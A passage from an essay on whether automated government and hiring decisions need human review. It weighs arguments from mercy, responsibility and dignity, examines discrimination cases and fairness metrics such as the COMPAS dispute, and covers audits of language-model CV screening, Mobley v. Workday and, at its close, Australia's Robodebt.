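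Huq accepts that this matters when the state blames someone for a past act, though he thinks the main harm is to deterrence, because people have less reason to behave well if their conduct does not affect the evidence. He also notes that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. The objection applies to the invented agency, which is deciding whether this claimant was overpaid in the past. But the remedy is to check her bank statements, which a machine can do. The blue screen shows what evidence an agency should need before it penalises someone, whether a person or a machine examines it.

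### Role-reversibility and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for an argument that does not rely on human accuracy at all. They expect the claim that people catch machines' mistakes to "wear thin as technology evolves". Their alternative is:

1. In a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment.
2. A human judge could have stood where the defendant stands, which makes the judgment an act of self-rule.
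3. A machine cannot be a defendant.
4. So people should keep some kinds of judgment even if machines become better at them.

The argument's main example is the criminal jury, whose members might one day be on trial themselves. On this argument, courts will not be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

One can object that role reversal is often a fiction. A tenured judge is unlikely to face a burglary charge, and a welfare officer with a secure salary may never claim benefits. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument requires only that reversal be possible, but the less likely it is, the less it will affect how anyone judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes the deeper objection that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving substantive ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in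 other ways. If the point is to restrain the powerful, for example, a law could subject ministers and their families to the same automated system as everybody else. The people who choose the system would then be vulnerable to it, although none of them would ever look at a particular defendant and think that it could have been them.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. That objection does not quite answer their argument, because a person with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who is able to show it. Similarly, a prisoner has no right to a pardon but could fairly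 complain if the state abolished the office that reads petitions.

The argument from mercy holds however accurate the machine becomes, because leniency does not make a sentence more accurate. But mercy matters most where the state punishes, so the argument applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to. Whether a claimant received too much money is mostly a question of fact, and mercy becomes relevant only later, when an official decides whether to make her repay.

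### Responsibility

Even the excellent machine wrongly flags ten people, and they will want someone to answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A system that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control, so it can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Those who want a human decision add that victims of serious harm should always have someone to hold responsible, and conclude that a person must decide. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse, because rare mistakes are hard to foresee.

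Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a doctor who confirms an AI system's diagnosis and is then answerable for it. They explain that the law holds people liable in order to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing. An institution can compensate victims too, and a large enough penalty can give it a reason to be more careful. The invented agency could not claim that it foresaw no errors under its original system, because it knew that about 85 percent of its flags were wrong, even if it didn't know which ones. Having an officer review each decision may even obscure who is responsible if she takes the blame for a system she has no power to change.

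The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite for this argument, have proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to approve each case. The tracking condition is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept that they may rightly be held responsible for its effects. The agency might meet the tracking condition if its system did not stop a payment when doing so would make the claimant lose her home, assuming that Parliament cared about that. It might meet the tracing condition if a named director understood the error rates and answered for them in public.

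### Dignity and the rule of law

The legal scholar Karen Yeung and the philosopher John Tasioulas both argue that how an institution reaches a decision can matter apart from whether the decision is right. One reason comes from the dignity argument, which holds that settling someone's fate by calculation is wrong because it treats a person as a thing. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) refers to "the irreducibility of dignity to mere calculation" and proposes red lines for high-stakes automation that even a person's consent could not override.

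Huq argues that "dignity" is too vague to justify a right to a human decision, citing a 2011 survey that found the US Supreme Court using the word in five senses. He also questions whether people treat one another with more dignity than machines do. A claimant may have to describe her poverty to a powerful stranger who dislikes her and ranks her in a few minutes, and she might prefer a machine that passes no judgement on her character. This is a strong objection to the red lines, which would force a human decider on people who don't want one. It applies much less to a right that claimants can waive, as long as those who insist on a human do not wait longer or fare worse.

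The more precise rule-of-law argument is that a state may use force against people only on grounds they can understand and challenge. A bare score gives no such grounds, so the state may not act on one. This seems right, but it leads to a demand for reasons, and a human decider is only one way to meet that demand. The Austrian phone customer in the last section was entitled to an explanation of an automated decision. Huq goes further and says that an algorithm already contains reasons, because people chose its data, variables and purpose. But those are reasons for having the system, and the claimant wants to know why it stopped her payment.

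A system such as Nevada's could write her a fluent explanation. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* reports that the law professor Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if a panel of people thought its opinions at least as good as a human judge's. But the system's explanation might be only a plausible story, unconnected with how it reached its result. A judge who gives a reason also has to apply it in the next similar case or explain why not, and can be embarrassed for doing neither. A machine-written explanation doesn't by itself commit anyone in this way, but an agency can commit itself by publishing the reason as its policy and following it.

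### Huq's case against a general right

Huq concludes that a right to a human decision must mean a right to have a person step in after a machine-learning system has classified somebody. People design every such system, so no decision is purely a machine's. He considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail.

Huq then considers an example that seems to count against his view. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that an error does not by itself prove that the state has wronged someone. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting that they will convict some innocent people. In his view, what matters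 is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed and whether adding human review would reduce the total number of errors.

Huq thinks it often would not. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He calls a safeguard "undue process" when it makes the people it is meant to protect worse off on the whole.

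The right to a human decision could be limited to people the system refuses. Huq gives the invented example of Elizabeth Taylor, whose claim the system correctly refused but who appeals anyway. Wealth, education and confidence may be better predictors of who appeals than the merit of the claim. The official who hears the appeals can't easily tell people like Elizabeth from people who were wrongly refused, and anyone like her who wins takes a benefit that a needier person could have had.

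In the invented agency, much depends on the quality of the machine. Suppose that one in ten flagged claimants appeals, whether or not the flag is right, and that the official decides four in five appeals correctly.

| | Original system | Excellent system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged claimants who appeal | 495 | 1 |
| Wrong flags corrected | 396 | about 1 |
| Overpaid claimants who appeal | 90 | 99 |
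| Overpaid claimants wrongly cleared | 18 | about 20 |

Appeals do far more good than harm with the original system, but with the excellent one they roughly double the number of mistakes, from 20 to about 39. The agency could limit the increase by letting officials overturn a flag only on new evidence. But anyone who defends appeals against a very accurate machine must accept that a hearing is worth some extra mistakes.

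Huq would rather spend the money on improving the system. If it lacks information that matters, he thinks the agency should add that information for everyone, because correcting one claimant's case leaves the fault in place for the next. He prefers audits and tests, and suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets professional standards and does not rely on flawed data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Langford (2020) similarly asks human-rights critics to weigh machine failures against human ones.

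He also considers benefits to society. Having to involve a person slows the state down, which might be welcome when the decision is whether to launch a drone strike. Human deciders can develop the law as circumstances change. A right to a human might also check the power of those who own the data. Huq grants that each of these benefits can matter, but thinks that relying on scattered individuals to appeal is an unreliable way to secure them.

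There are good replies to Huq's argument. We do not usually give up a right because it produces more errors in total. If a panel of statisticians convicted more accurately than juries, many people would still want a jury, and Huq's method of counting errors cannot show that they are mistaken. His proposed right also has a practical weakness, because a claimant can't tell from her own case whether the system is well calibrated. An agency can also use both appeals and audits. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to governing the system as a whole. Appeals can reveal faults that auditors then correct, and Huq allows that individual review may help to detect them. Someone in Catherine Taylor's position also needs somewhere to live while those faults are being corrected.

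Huq's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He writes that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future, and that much of what courts decide has one. If the welfare rules include terms like "hardship" or "good cause", he and Binns may well agree about who should apply them. But he wrote this in 2020, before language models could draft a ruling on such questions, so the claim that machines can't produce an answer is no longer a good enough reason to reserve these questions for people.

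### What affected people think fair

In most earlier experiments that compared a human decision-maker with a machine, people thought the human was fairer. David Lat, a legal commentator, mentions a "human-AI fairness gap" for judges in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. But these comparisons do not show whether people value a human working alongside a machine, the arrangement most laws require.

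Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how human involvement affects people's views of automated decisions. They interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then showed 223 participants an online scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. They varied whether a human took part in the decision, whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public. Participants judged the human and machine together to be more able and more benevolent than the machine alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also credited the combination with more integrity. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own. Participants who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also thought the process fairer.

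Earlier evidence was mixed. Yurrita and colleagues report two studies that found no significant difference between full automation and human supervision. In one, a person supervised every decision, and in the other, only those the system was unsure about. Having a human involved may not be enough to impress people.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific between April and August 2025. Each participant rated how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make one of four decisions, about medical insurance, hiring, a prison sentence or a mortgage. Participants significantly preferred humans for three of the four. They valued human judgement, an understanding of context and attention to things not captured in numbers, but they worried about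 bias in humans as well as machines. They were paid to spend about fifteen minutes on an imagined decision, and people whose own mortgage is at stake may feel differently.

Results like these can't settle whether people are owed a human decision. Part of the preference seems to rest on beliefs about accuracy. In the rental experiment, the human's effect on perceived fairness was partly explained by perceived ability, and Bosri's participants described unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy. Some of them might change their minds about a machine that made a tenth as many mistakes. Yurrita and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people prefer humans because they expect to find them easier to persuade, an understandable hope that guilty claimants share.

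Feelings of fairness can also be mistaken. An agency could make claimants feel better treated by adding a friendly officer who approves every flag, without changing a single decision. Attitudes also change, and Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising today will strike our children as "merely sensible and mundane". The surveys are still useful because people who feel unfairly treated may stop cooperating with an agency, although researchers dispute how strong that effect is. The reasons participants give matter more than the percentages. When they say that a person can consider what the numbers leave out, they are making Binns's argument, and its merit doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

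### How much human involvement each argument supports

The arguments from role-reversibility and mercy support having a human decide every case, but only when the state is judging and punishing someone. People should decide criminal convictions and prison sentences, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. These arguments are hard to extend to 100,000 benefit checks, most of which end with the claimant being paid.

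The arguments from a hearing and from individual justice support an appeal to a human. A person must be able to put her case to someone who can weigh what the system left out and change the result, but decisions that nobody contests don't need this. If a stopped payment would mean missed rent, a hearing three months later comes too late, so the agency should offer one before it acts. With the excellent machine, there would be at most 1,000 hearings. At twenty minutes each, they would take about 333 hours, compared with 1,950 for the original system's 5,850 flags. More accurate machines therefore reduce the time spent on hearings, but also the chance that a hearing finds a mistake. The version of the dignity argument that lets people choose also supports an appeal, since it requires only that a human be available to those who want one.

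The arguments from responsibility and the rule of law support a weaker requirement than a human decision. They require an institution to give reasons, compensate people it has wronged and have a named person in charge who understands the system. Someone who accepts only these two arguments could let a highly accurate machine stop payments by itself.

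## The view that human checks are needed because automated decisions discriminate

A system can make few mistakes overall and still make most of them about the same kind of people. If the excellent machine from the last section wrongly flagged ten claimants and all ten were born abroad, its accuracy would do little to answer their complaint. People can want human checks for this reason without believing that anyone is owed a human decision. They would accept a machine that treated groups fairly, but they doubt that it will unless someone checks its decisions.

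The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, claims in its position page *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that automated systems "often reflect embedded bias". It calls for transparency, due process for the people affected and assessments of likely bias, and it wants governments to use only systems that outsiders can audit. Whether these demands require a person to review each case depends on how the discrimination arises.

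### How a system comes to discriminate

*Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, lists five ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, taken from the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Designers can cause this discrimination when they define what the system looks for, label past cases, collect data, choose variables, or rely on proxies. Thresholds and feedback can widen the resulting gaps.

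An automated system discriminates most directly when it uses the protected trait itself. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, as Amnesty International (2021) describes in *Xenophobic Machines*. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but had no information about why they scored high. Officials across the wider benefits system wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters or demanded that they repay everything over small mistakes, and many went deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality and for keeping data on dual nationality that it should have deleted, which still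 covered about 1.4 million people in 2018.

The nationality variable could easily have been deleted, but a system can also learn the same preference from its labels. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to decide which applicants to interview. Its designer had adjusted it until it agreed with the human selectors at least 90 percent of the time. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that the program marked down women and people with non-European names because the selectors had done so. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview for this reason. The program did very well on the school's own test because that test measured agreement with the selectors whose prejudice the program had copied.

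A label can also measure the wrong thing without reflecting anyone's prejudice. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. A model trained on punctuality will then rank them lower, even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

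Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented a much larger case in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and did not use race. The researchers compared the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and at that score Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care, so a low predicted cost could mean either good health or poor access to doctors. Had the algorithm ranked people by health, Black patients would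 have made up 46.5 percent of those who qualified instead of 17.7 percent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to have the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

Critics of hiring software most often mention discrimination through proxies. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists graduation year, postcode, continuous employment and speech patterns in a video interview as examples. Graduation year closely indicates a person's age. A gap in employment is a weaker clue, but many gaps are caused by illness, disability or childcare. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group when they use AI in employment decisions. Banning named proxies is useful but limited, because a model with hundreds of inputs can infer a postcode from the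 others.

Sometimes the problem is that a system has too little data about a group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores were less precise for low-income and minority applicants, whose credit files contain fewer past loans. A bank can't easily tell a safe borrower from a risky one when both have thin files, so it refuses both. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of these applicants' disadvantage in approvals. A better model would not help much, because the files don't contain the information it would need.

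The threshold then turns differences in score into differences in treatment. Suppose scores in two groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. A threshold that lets through half of the first group lets through 46 percent of the second, a difference few people would notice. A threshold that lets through only the top 2.3 percent of the first group lets through 1.8 percent of the second, or about a fifth fewer. US agencies have a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's is evidence of adverse impact. By that rule, the same small gap in scores is evidence of adverse impact at the higher threshold but not at the lower one.

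Finally, a system's output can become its next training data. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a published policing algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. It would have sent officers mostly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although survey estimates suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. When they simulated officers finding extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions pointed more strongly to the same places. Oakland's police were not using the tool, but Rotterdam did rebuild its welfare model each year on records of the people it had chosen to investigate. An agency can break this feedback loop by also investigating a small random sample, though that means burdening some people only to check the system.

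### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about most of these dangers when it built Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version, though it used no protected traits, wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The city responded by reweighting the training data so that, among past applicants whom caseworkers had thought worth investigating, those with a non-Western background counted for less and those with a Western background counted for more. In tests this largely removed the difference in wrongful flags.

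When the city then tried Smart Check on real applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also failed to reduce the number of investigations, so the city abandoned it.

Critics of welfare algorithms can point out that a careful city, with time, money and outside advice, still failed. Its staff had chosen sensible measures and met them on past data, but the new applicants differed from the old ones. Supporters can reply that the checks worked. During a limited trial, staff compared the error rates of different groups, found a problem that no caseworker could have seen from her own applications alone, and stopped.

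The case also raises the question of who should make these choices. An advisory council that included benefit recipients opposed the project from early on and doubted that the city should score applicants for suspicion at all. The designers could not resolve that objection with fairness tests, because a system that treats every group equally still flags people who have done nothing wrong.

### Language models that rank job applicants

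Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort job applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software usually extracts facts from each CV, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores the match and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. A firm that builds such a tool on another company's model may be unable to learn how that company trained it, and so may struggle to produce the evidence that the EU's AI Act requires.

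An outsider can still test such a tool by submitting the same CV under different names, so that any consistent difference in the result comes from the name. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, with about 361,000 invented CVs and five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Among candidates with the same qualifications, most of the models scored women higher than men but Black men lower than white men. The differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

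That is small for one application, but the same model may assess an applicant at fifty firms. If twenty recruiters with different prejudices made the decisions instead, their prejudices would sometimes cancel out.

Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models picked the CV with the woman's name in about 57 percent of the comparisons. They also favoured whichever CV came first in the prompt. This bias is unrelated to any protected trait, but it is unfair to the candidate listed second. A recruiter reading one recommendation at a time would not notice it, but a tester could find it quickly by swapping the order of the CVs.

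In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that measured bias depends heavily on the test set-up. Several models gave nearly equal results in simple tests after a short instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, and told the models to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a different kind of model, which ranks CVs by their similarity to a job description. It preferred names associated with white people in 85 percent of their tests.

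The four audits differ on which groups are disadvantaged. I would not expect them to agree, since they used different models, prompts and jobs. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit, whether reassuring or alarming, and has to test its own tool with its own instructions, and again after each update. Name-swapping detects whether a model reacts to a name, but it holds constant the career gaps and colleges that might work as proxies among real applicants. The audits also tested models acting alone, while in most firms a recruiter sees the ranking before anyone gets the job.

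### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal test of hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, so the tools favour people who resemble current staff. This would be the St George's problem on a far larger scale. Workday disputes the claim and says its technology looks only at qualifications. Even if that is true, it would not settle the case, because Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but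 let the disparate impact claims proceed, and a neutral-looking qualification can have a disparate impact.

In June 2026 the judge allowed most of the amended complaint to proceed. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that the complaint alleges the software uses employment gaps as "proxy indicators", which could harm people with disabilities or illnesses. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to dissolve a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim since she provisionally allowed the group in May 2025. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

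Workday mainly argues that employers make the decisions. Each customer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject, so in the company's view a court would have to examine the jobs one by one. It adds that there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the 15,000. The judge took a different view in 2025, writing in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants is "susceptible to common proof". If she keeps to that view, the plaintiffs will have to prove their case with statistics about everyone the tools handled.

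Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two further arguments from the filings. Workday says that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants at both sets of employers. Workday's stronger argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not contain it.

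BIN 1230, citing the plaintiffs' filing, reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications would therefore be rejected even without discrimination, and nobody can tell from Mobley's rejections alone whether discrimination caused any of them.

Private lawsuits now matter more in the United States because the federal government has withdrawn from this area. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. Some states have moved the other way. Legal 500 reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they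 relied on an AI tool.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Anyone who checks a system for discrimination has to decide what to compare. The best-known dispute over this choice concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica checked whether more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, were charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

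Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. About 63 percent of the Black defendants rated medium or high risk went on to be charged with a new crime, as did 59 percent of the white defendants with those ratings. Both sets of figures were correct, but ProPublica had compared false positive rates, while Northpointe had compared precision.

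Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why a tool can rarely satisfy both sides. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let the miss rate be the share of people with the trait whom the system fails to flag. Then:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The formula comes from counting flags. The system correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − miss rate) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of the people without the trait.

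Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 people, and the base rate is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,050 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| People without the trait | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of those with the trait. But a person without the trait is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The tool could lower group A's false positive rate to 12 percent at the same precision only by missing 82.5 percent of the people in group A who have the trait. If it kept the miss rate at 30 percent, its precision in group A would have to rise to 86 percent, and a flag would then be more reliable in group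 A than in group B. ProPublica's figures fit the formula. About 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones faced new charges. Combined with the precision and miss rates of the tool ProPublica studied, those shares give the false positive rates it reported, 45 and 23 percent.

The three measures can all be equal across the two groups if the groups have the same base rate or if the system makes no mistakes. Greater accuracy helps even if some mistakes remain. With a precision of 99 percent and a miss rate of 1 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be 1 percent and 0.25 percent. That ratio is still four to one, but few people would be affected.

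The base rates may also be wrong. Broward County's records show who was charged, and police may charge people in some neighbourhoods for things they overlook in others. If so, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and a tool that looks equally precise for both groups is being measured on how well it predicts charges rather than reoffending. Chouldechova's formula cannot correct for this because it assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

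### What someone has to decide

People who hold this view argue that because, for mathematical reasons, no system can normally satisfy every measure of fairness, someone must choose between them, justify the choice to the people it affects, and notice the cases that the chosen measure misses. A computer can calculate all the measures and find the threshold that best satisfies any one of them, but it can't decide which group should bear which mistakes without being told what matters.

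Choosing a fairness measure is a policy question on which reasonable people can disagree, and the right choice seems to depend on what a flag does. If it suspends someone's benefit, the worst mistake is to flag the innocent, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates across groups. If it admits a patient to a care programme, the worst mistake is to overlook the sick, so miss rates matter more. A lender may care most about precision, because it prices loans on the assumption that a given score means the same for everybody.

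The AI Act requires developers to look for bias but does not name a measure of fairness. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize this omission and worry that it will leave companies unsure of their liability. A single compulsory measure would be clearer, but it would make a benefits agency and a hospital guard against the same kind of error when they should guard against different ones.

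US employment law is more definite. It first compares selection rates, then lets the employer show that its criteria are related to the job. But an employer who finds a gap can't set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race, sex, religion or national origin in employment tests. The employer has to change the variables, the label or the test itself. That takes more thought than moving a cut-off, but it also worked best in the hospital case.

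### Reviewers of single cases and auditors of totals

None of this yet shows that a person should review each decision. Every measure in the COMPAS dispute is a rate across a group, which a reviewer can't work out from a single file.

Suppose a fifth of the invented agency's claimants have a migrant background. Suppose also that 1 percent of claimants are overpaid, both in this group and among the rest, and that the system flags 90 percent of those in each group. But its 4,950 wrong flags fall on one group at a higher rate than the other.

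| | Migrant background | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Not overpaid | 19,800 | 79,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,980 (10%) | 2,970 (3.75%) |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 720 |
| Precision | 8% | 20% |

Blameless claimants with a migrant background are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as other blameless claimants. A reviewer who reads twenty flagged files a day sees about seven from this group, of whom usually one or none has been overpaid, and thirteen others, of whom two or three have. After some months she might wonder why the first group's flags are so often wrong. But to see that the system is singling the group out, she would need to know that it makes up only a fifth of all claimants, compared with 37 percent of her files. An auditor with data on all claimants could see this on the first day.

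The reviewer could still prevent most of the harm without noticing the pattern. If she looked at each flag before the payment stopped and always judged correctly, nobody would lose money wrongly. The remaining harm would be that people with a migrant background were checked more often. Real reviewers may fall short of this, and they have prejudices of their own.

Reviewing flagged cases helps least when the system selects people for a benefit, because reviewers never see the people it passed over. In the health programme, doctors could add patients with somewhat lower scores, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than a better label would have. Similarly, a recruiter who carefully reads a shortlist of ten does not protect the 300 people the software left off it.

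Auditors can miss discrimination too. An auditor who had compared the health algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have passed it, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the bias because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict and had medical records to compare it with. An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and organisations often don't record that, partly because privacy law discourages them. The EU has now widened permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, which Naranjo and Day, in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, list among the changes they think weaken the AI Act. Their concern is fair, since a file of everyone's ethnicity can be misused, as the Dutch list of dual nationals shows. But without such data, experts in future cases like Workday will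 have nothing to analyse.

Individual cases also help auditors decide where to look. In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefits of about 300 families who used the same childcare agency. Working from individual files, their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed how many of them had a foreign background. She spent years pursuing the matter before journalists and members of parliament took it up. Audits by sex or race alone can miss discrimination against a group defined by both. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Black women gained and Black men lost, so an auditor who compared only Black with white applicants could have found little wrong.

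Disabilities vary so much that a firm may never have enough applicants with a particular one to test statistically whether its software discriminates against them. US and EU law also require employers to make reasonable adjustments for individual disabled applicants. If software scores video interviews partly on speech, an applicant with a stammer needs someone who can set the score aside and interview him another way, even if the software treats disabled applicants fairly on average. For most applicants, protection against discrimination depends less on someone reviewing their individual cases than on the people who chose what the software predicts, tested it and can withdraw it.

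## The view that human checks are needed because the data are often wrong

People who hold this view want somebody to check the facts of a case before an agency or a company acts on them. An auditor can find discrimination by comparing groups, but that will not reveal that one claimant's employer typed an extra zero. A mistake like that usually concerns a single person, who is often the only one able to notice it.

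TDWI's *The Role of Human-in-the-Loop in AI-Driven Data Management*, an article by a technology executive, offers an everyday example of this view. A hospital's scheduling software gives a high-risk heart patient low priority because his record misclassifies him, and a clinician familiar with the case corrects the error. The article names no hospital, so the story is an illustration, not evidence. The clinician succeeds because she knows something about the patient that did not come from the record, which matters in every case below.

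### What can be wrong with the data

A record can be false, out of date or missing. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit. Most child benefit overpayments happen because parents have not told HMRC about a change, such as a move abroad, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The GDPR requires accurate data, but an agency can't update a record if nobody has told it what changed.

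Organisations also mix up the records of different people, and a file that contains someone else's history can look complete and consistent. They often match files on name and date of birth, which are less distinctive than they seem. Suppose 10,000 people share a common name and their birth dates fall evenly over 60 years. They form about 50 million pairs, and there are about 21,900 possible dates, so roughly 2,300 pairs will share a date of birth. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged, had a stranger's criminal record attached to her name in this way.

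Data can also be accurate without showing what an agency needs to know. An airline's list may correctly show that a mother booked a flight to Spain in June, but not where she lives.

Finally, organisations often learn outcomes only for the people they accept. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its credit score underrates self-employed people, it will lend to few of them and collect little evidence that the score is wrong. The outcomes it does record may all be correct, unlike the biased labels in the last section.

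### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts from accurate figures. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes how the department took each person's annual income figure from the tax office, averaged it over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefit.

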